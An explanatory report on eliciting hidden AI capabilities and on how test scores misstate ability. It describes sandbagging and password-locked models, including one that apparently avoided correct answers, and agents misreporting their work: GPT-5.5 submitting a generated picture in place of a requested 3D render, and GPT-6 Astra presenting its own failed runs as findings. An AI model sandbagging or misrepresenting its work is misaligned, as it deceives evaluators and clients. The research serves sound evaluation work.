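Fine-tuning on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability in programming and mathematics. MMLU's multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, possibly because the correct letter out of four gives the model at most two bits of information, whereas a worked solution shows it a whole way of answering.

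Fine-tuning on one solution cannot teach a model to program, so the ability must already have been in the weights. With thousands of examples, it would be harder to tell whether fine-tuning had revealed the ability or created it. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes formal definitions to distinguish the two, because evaluators who confuse them may credit a model with an ability they have just taught it.

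The quality of the examples mattered more than their number. When the examples came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama-7B but often scored far below its own score with the password. Adding more of these examples did not close the gap.

Testers who have no good examples but can recognise a right answer can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model wrote 640 answers, and the software kept the best 64, trained the model on them, and repeated the cycle 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden programming ability. It worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

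These experiments provide less evidence about prompting. On MMLU, Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked model to answer badly even when the prompt contained a correctly solved example, and they note that few-shot prompting is sometimes not enough. But they did not try to make the locks resist clever prompts, so they consider their models a poor test of prompting. They also warn that fine-tuning may need more examples to reveal an ability that nobody has deliberately trained and then hidden.

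### Prompting and fine-tuning on the same hidden abilities

A direct comparison comes from Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*. They first told four open models to answer MMLU questions wrongly and gave them an incentive to do so. They then tried to recover the right answers in several ways. Two changed only the input, by adding five correctly solved examples or by starting the model's reply with a phrase that committed it to answering correctly. Another was LoRA fine-tuning on four correct examples, and the table gives its average over five trials:

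| Model | Told to fail | Reply started for it | Five solved examples | Fine-tuned with LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B | 24.3% | 30.8% | 15.6% | 64.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.3% | 67.8% | 73.0% | 57.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% | 42.3% | 51.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 16.5% | 27.8% | 20.0% | 74.5% |

Testers who used only prompts would have badly underestimated Llama, while those who relied on fine-tuning would have underestimated Qwen. Fine-tuning was also erratic with so few examples. Qwen's score had a standard deviation of 11 points across trials.

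Some of the scores are low enough to suggest that the model is hiding its ability. On a set of school science questions, most with four options, Mistral scored 6.4% after seeing the solved examples. Guessing would give about 25%, so unless many answers were in the wrong format, Mistral was probably identifying the right options and avoiding them. Testers would not see such below-chance scores from a model that imitates a weaker one, as Greenblatt and colleagues' models did.

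Niyigaba and colleagues also tested four Mistral models with password locks trained into their weights. Two of them had also undergone circuit breaking, a further stage of training that changes the network's internal activity when the password is missing.

| Locked model | Reply started for it | Five solved examples | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password only, base | 57.0% | 57.8% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
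| Password only, instruction-tuned | 50.3% | 51.4% | 21.5% | 17.8% |
| Circuit-broken, base | 60.8% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 58.4% |
| Circuit-broken, instruction-tuned | 25.4% | 28.1% | 34.0% | 29.4% |

Here prompting did better than fine-tuning on both models with an ordinary lock. This need not conflict with the earlier study, where fine-tuning needed hundreds of examples only for multiple-choice questions. Testers have to try several methods and report the highest score, because they cannot know in advance which will work.

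### When fine-tuning fails too

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, measured success as the share of the hidden performance that a method brings back:

recovery = (score after − locked score) / (score with password − locked score)

If a model scores 25% when locked, 85% with the password and 79% after fine-tuning, then fine-tuning has recovered 54 of the 60 percentage points lost to locking, or 90%. Across eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% on average. A figure above 100% means the fine-tuned model slightly outscored the model with the password.

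Their own method compares the network's internal activity when the model answers honestly and when it holds back, then sets a few internal values to their honest levels while the model runs. The prompt and weights stay the same. This recovered 94–101%, but it needs examples of the model answering honestly, which the researchers got by using the password. Without the password, recovery fell to about 28% in a test on hazardous knowledge.

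Le and colleagues then added circuit breaking to a locked model, and every method they tried failed, including fine-tuning, which recovered at most 19%. The model still had the ability, since it scored almost as well as the original when given the password. Niyigaba and colleagues had more success fine-tuning a circuit-broken model, so the result depends on the model and the lock.

Le and colleagues cite the view that prompting gives a lower bound on a model's abilities, while tests that alter its weights or internal activity give an upper bound. Their circuit-broken model shows that the upper bound is not strict. Fine-tuning can reveal more than prompting does, but failing to find an ability by fine-tuning does not prove that it is absent.

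How testers score answers can also mislead them. On a circuit-broken model released by another team, the new method seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the method recovered only 35% when they counted just the coherent answers.

### Measuring gains in training compute

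These studies measure the gap in points on a test, and ten points on one test may be worth much more than ten on another. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert each improvement into the extra training computation that would have produced it, which they call the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a model trained with computation C scores p, and that a better prompt raises this to p*. If a model without the better prompt would need computation C′ to reach p*, then

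compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

One of their examples uses Google's PaLM. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, the version with 62 billion parameters did better with a chain of thought than the version with 540 billion did without one. Both had trained on 780 billion tokens. A common estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens, which gives

C ≈ 6 × (62 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations

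C′ ≈ 6 × (540 × 10⁹) × (780 × 10⁹) ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations

The ratio is about 8.7, so the prompt helped about as much as a ninefold increase in training. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because the smaller model outperformed the larger one. However, writing out the reasoning can make each answer up to ten times as expensive.

The figure applies only to a particular task and family of models. Solved examples in the prompt helped as much as multiplying the training computation by about 2 on two of GPT-3's tests and by more than 26 on another. Chains of thought were equivalent to a smaller increase on newer models than on PaLM. A very large figure may mainly mean that extra training does little for that task, and the figure is meaningless if a model without the enhancement cannot do the task at all.

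Safety testers can use the measure to estimate roughly how much a model might improve after its release without being retrained from scratch. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, which means introducing safeguards before a model reaches a level of ability that testers consider dangerous. If testers expected new prompting methods to be worth a ninefold increase in training compute, they could treat a model trained with 10²⁴ operations as if it had used 9 × 10²⁴.

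### One model, 62.7% or 99.9%

Large gaps also occur in current models that nobody has locked. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The score depends on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results in two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, called the Provider Adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

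| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, testers might have concluded that the model needed as much reasoning as possible and still could not master the games. With the adapter, it did almost perfectly even with its reasoning effort set to none. The run with maximum effort cost about $17,000 with the adapter, compared with $26,000 in the standard harness. These differences are much larger than those between harnesses in SkillsBench.

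The gap persisted in a later model. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% in November 2026. According to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), that score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup.

OpenAI had found the cause in July by examining an earlier model's attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of deleting it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in showing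 its models at their best, but ARC Prize's tests of GPT-6 Astra later found a bigger difference.

ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the adapter to show what a model can do with the features its developer designed for it. Anyone who wants to say what a model cannot do needs the second kind of test.

### What evaluators should try

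*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025 by the British government's AI Security Institute, calls for testing models at the upper limit of their abilities. It mentions carefully written prompts and access to outside tools as ways to improve a model after training, and warns against underestimating what models can do. The institute also analyses transcripts of agents' runs, according to its *Science of Evaluations* page. OpenAI read its model's attempts and discovered that the model was losing its memory.

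Greenblatt and colleagues also recommend fine-tuning, even when testers have only a few good examples. Testers still need better tools and harnesses, because fine-tuning alone cannot show what a model would do with a web browser or inside an agent.

The examples have to be good enough to bring out the ability being tested. Anthropic tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities partly by fine-tuning it on answers from an earlier version of Claude. Greenblatt and colleagues argue that their results with Llama-7B's examples weaken the conclusions from such a test, because a model trained on a weaker model's answers may still perform well below its best. This problem will grow if models surpass human experts, because nobody will be able to write examples as good as the models' best work.

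<!-- Note for the editor: the brief asks for "The Elicitation Game" (Hofstätter et al., 2025). The researcher's tool refused that paper and the researcher did not read it, so its findings are left out, including the summaries of them in Le and colleagues and Niyigaba and colleagues. The section uses those two papers for their own results. The 70.3% for GPT-6.2 Astra is on none of the researcher's pages; it comes from the brief and the state-of-AI summary, which credits Mowshowitz quoting ARC Prize, and needs checking. Of the evaluators' guidance, the researcher reached only short excerpts from the AI Security Institute; guidance from METR, the EU and NIST is missing. -->

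## Does an expert-level test score mean expert work?

A weak prompt or harness can make a model look less able than it is, but a high score can also overstate its ability. The model may have seen the questions before, the researchers may have given one side of a comparison an advantage, or the test may leave out most of what experts do at work.

### What tilts a comparison

If a test's questions were in a model's training data, the model may repeat the answers without being able to work them out. Researchers can check for this by repeating the test with newer material. The strategy card game Slay the Spire is nearly a decade old, so training data could include plenty of writing about it. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI therefore also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. At the hardest setting, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of games in the original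 and 35% in the sequel. The sequel's hardest setting is easier, so these figures aren't directly comparable, but a model that relied only on its training data would probably have done badly in the new game.

Leaked test questions usually favour prompting, because researchers tend to prompt a recent commercial model, trained on much of the public web, and compare it with an older or smaller model they have fine-tuned. If both start from the same base model, the leak helps both. Fine-tuning benefits when the training and test questions come from the same templates, as they did in StatQA.

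Choosing a prompt by its test score also favours prompting. If ten prompts would each get 60% right in the long run, each score on a 200-question test has a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points. If the ten scores varied independently, the highest would average about 65%. The real inflation would be smaller, because all ten prompts are tested on the same questions. Held-out questions protect against this, as they did for Medprompt, but SkillOpt accepted an edit whose small gain was probably due to chance. Picking the best of several fine-tuned models by test score would favour fine-tuning, but researchers usually try fewer because each one costs more.

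Unequal effort can tilt a comparison between prompting and fine-tuning in either direction. Collini and colleagues gave their base models ten prompts and the fine-tuned Verilog models only one, which favoured prompting. Dong, Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4o a general instruction without solved examples, which favoured the model they had trained on network standards. The effect can be very large, as with GPT-6 Astra's two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3.

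A weak human baseline, such as StatQA's six postgraduates, makes prompted and fine-tuned models look equally expert, so it doesn't favour either. It becomes a problem for the comparison when researchers have tested only one of them against people, because a prompted model that "beats experts" may then seem better than a fine-tuned model that nobody compared with experts.

Results also vary from run to run. In tests for *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same answers every time it repeated four difficult genetics problems from GeneBench-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated its answer only 25% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 17%. Opus was still unreliable, solving only 42% of the problems. Random variation favours neither prompting nor fine-tuning unless someone reports only the best run.

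Prompt wording can bias a comparison between models. A bare prompt may understate what a general-purpose model can do, and an unfamiliar prompt can ruin a fine-tuned model's score, as happened with VeriThoughts-14B. Testing each model with several prompts, and choosing its prompt on questions that aren't used for the final score, would remove most of this bias.

### Right answers that ignored the data

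Even a fair comparison can measure the wrong thing. BAISBench gives an agent a question, possible answers and data from single-cell experiments, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. Zhang and Li tested whether a right answer shows, as intended, that the agent analysed the data.

They first looked for questions they could answer by computing a simple statistic from the supplied data, such as which cell type has the highest average activity of a certain gene. Only 22 of the 193 questions qualified. In four of those, the data did not support the official answer, which left 18 for the experiment. A more complicated analysis might answer some of the other 171, but a high score on the whole benchmark is weak evidence of skill in data analysis.

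For each of the 18 questions, Zhang and Li made three kinds of edited data:

- A neutral edit shuffles the cells and genes and renames the labels. The right answer stays the same.
- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question. The agent should now report that the data cannot settle the matter.
- A reversal makes a different answer correct, for example by moving a gene's activity to another type of cell.

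They recalculated the statistic on every edited file to confirm that the edit had worked. They also had to remove accidental clues. During development, one agent read an old file name inside a compressed file and discovered from it that two genes had changed places.

Ordinary accuracy counts every right answer on the original data. Zhang and Li's stricter measure, evidence-grounded accuracy, counts a right answer only if the same agent also passes two checks. After the withdrawal, the agent must change its answer or say the evidence is insufficient. After the reversal, it must switch to the newly correct answer.

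| Model | Accuracy with data | Accuracy without data | Followed the reversal | Evidence-grounded accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 85% | 59% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 89% | 52% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87% | 74% | 72% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 81% | 65% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 80% | 63% | 35% |

The Claude models averaged 95% with the data and 83% with only the question and some background, so the data added just 12 points. Their evidence-grounded accuracy averaged 41%. Neutral edits changed their answers no more often than running the agent again did, so the editing itself had not confused them.

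After a withdrawal, the Claude agents reported in only 35% of runs that the data were insufficient to answer the question, and in 84% of those runs they gave the official answer anyway. One question was which gene identifies endothelial cells, the cells that line blood vessels. The agent noticed that PECAM1 was missing from the data, then chose it as "the only option left", and the benchmark gave the answer full marks.

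The benchmark partly causes such answers by forcing a choice. When Zhang and Li added an option for insufficient data, the credit that Claude agents received after a withdrawal fell by more than half, while their accuracy on the original data did not change. The agents had often already noticed the problem, and this small change to the prompt was enough to make them act on it.

Failures to follow reversals are harder to excuse. Most of the runs that kept the old answer never mentioned a conflict, though a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict established biology. The agents followed 67% of the reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types, only slightly more than the 61% they followed overall.

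The agents could do the analysis. On ten questions about genes, Zhang and Li replaced every gene's name with a meaningless code. The Claude agents' accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while their accuracy with data barely changed. The share of reversals they followed rose from 58% to 93%. When they could see the real names, the agents seem to have sometimes relied on what they already knew about the genes instead of the evidence.

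That may also be why Haiku, the least accurate model, had the highest evidence-grounded accuracy. Part of its lead came from changing its answer after a withdrawal without saying that anything was missing. When Zhang and Li required an explicit statement, every agent scored between 17% and 28%. With only 18 questions, the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the drop from ordinary accuracy is too large to be due to chance.

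A comparison of prompting with fine-tuning on such a benchmark would favour whichever model had memorised more biology, which could be a large general-purpose model or one fine-tuned on the field's papers. Either way, the higher score would not show that the model was better at analysing data. BixBench3 is less vulnerable to this problem because an agent could hardly recall a whole table of gene counts.

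### Epoch's everyday tasks

A test can also measure a skill correctly and still miss most of a job. In October 2026, Epoch AI's staff looked for this gap by giving six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to researching data centres. According to Mantell and Stewart, each model received about as much background as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task and no help.

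The leading models' work met an average of 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee. Hong and colleagues still consider this a failure, because someone would have to find and fix the remaining faults. They also warn that the easier criteria may account for much of that 65%. Models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but had trouble turning them into workable experiments.

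In November, Hong tested six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. None met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached the level of a contractor in analysing a data centre. The six included the two models that led Epoch's own benchmark index, so high benchmark scores did not guarantee acceptable work.

Hong describes faults that many supervisors of junior researchers would recognize. The models reused existing ideas, stayed with their first attempt, and struggled to identify the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

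Epoch is one organisation with unusual work, and 11 tasks are too few to represent office work in general. Its staff also set the standard and did the marking.

### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index covers much more varied work. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025) to measure how much remote work AI can automate. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, it contains 240 real projects from freelancers on Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

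In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%, or 6 of the 240 projects. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or 38 projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, which would be about 99 projects.

These are general-purpose models, so the rise shows how much of this work they can do without a specialist model for each trade. Better models are only part of the reason for the rise. For its later tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent up to 24 hours per project and a computer with more than 30 professional programs. A second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the project reached its spending limit. That limit was $50 for most models and $150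 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Nobody has published how much of the improvement came from each change.

The Center for AI Safety also tried to replace the human judges with a model. It adjusted this automated judge until the results matched the human judges' on four older models, then used it on two newer ones. The automated judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the human judges accepted 6.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the rates were 18.8% and 8.3%. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the human judges did.

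A judge can miss a serious flaw in work that looks good. In one of GPT-5.5's projects, the client wanted realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 built a malformed 3D model and submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead. To notice this, a judge has to inspect the 3D file, which requires skill with professional software that the agents often lack. Many studies of prompts and personas also rely on language models to mark the answers. These studies may rank the prompts and personas correctly, but a high mark from a language model is poor evidence that an expert or a client would accept the work.

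### Missing context or poor judgement?

A better prompt should help if models fail at real work because they lack information. Bing Liu, director of research at Scale AI, a data company that helped develop the index, told Tech Brew (2025) that agents had difficulty with ambiguous briefs, complicated tools and long tasks. The difficulty with ambiguous briefs suggests that missing context is part of the problem. But according to Epoch AI, reviewers had checked that the freelance tasks' instructions and materials were complete. A professional had also completed each project, though they may have been able to ask the client questions.

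Scale AI analysed the failed submissions from 2025 and found that 45.6% were below professional quality and 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, with cut-off videos, missing files or empty folders. Another 17.6% had technical problems. A prompt can tell an agent to open every file before submitting it, and the later critic agent does much the same. Work below professional quality is harder to fix with an instruction, because the agent has to recognise what is wrong with it.

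Epoch's examples suggest more clearly that the problem is judgement. For one graphic, the models received many examples of Epoch's style, yet Claude Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple one. The information was in the prompt, but the model did not infer what the examples had in common.

In another task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. One line in the prompt, such as "check that every run finished before you interpret the results", would probably have prevented this. But somebody would have had to foresee the mistake to write that line, whereas an experienced researcher would check without being told.

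The line between context and judgement is less clear than it seems, because once a specialist writes down a judgement, it becomes context that any agent can read. This happened with the hydrologist's choice of distribution in SkillsBench. Written rules work well for mistakes that recur, but they help much less with work that is different each time, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

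Research on new methods is an extreme case. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper that the models had not seen. The agents used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best result achieved only 15% of the improvement from the human researchers' technique. Describing that technique in the prompt could have closed the gap, but then the agents would not have invented anything.

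Agents also fail for reasons unrelated to context or judgement. The Center for AI Safety found that they still could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music or trying out a real-time game. But they took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming projects that would take a person hours. Overall, agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that had taken people longer, so a job's length is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

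Epoch's evidence therefore suggests that poor judgement now matters more than missing context, at least in research and design. Self-criticism may not be enough to fix this if models prefer their own work to better work by people. But the weakness is not permanent. Epoch removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that step. Researchers could test the cause more directly by giving a model a manager's comments on one task and seeing whether it avoids the same kind of mistake on the next.

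<!-- Note for the editor: two primary pages did not open in full. The 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from the brief and the state-of-AI summary, which credit Anthropic's launch page; the researcher's excerpt of that page does not show the figure. The details of Epoch AI's November test (the contractor's level and the typical faults) come from the same two places and need checking against Hong's report. The project counts of 6, 38 and 99 are calculated from the percentages, assuming all 240 projects. The excerpt from Epoch AI on freelance task packages appears to describe the Remote Labor Index but does not name it. -->
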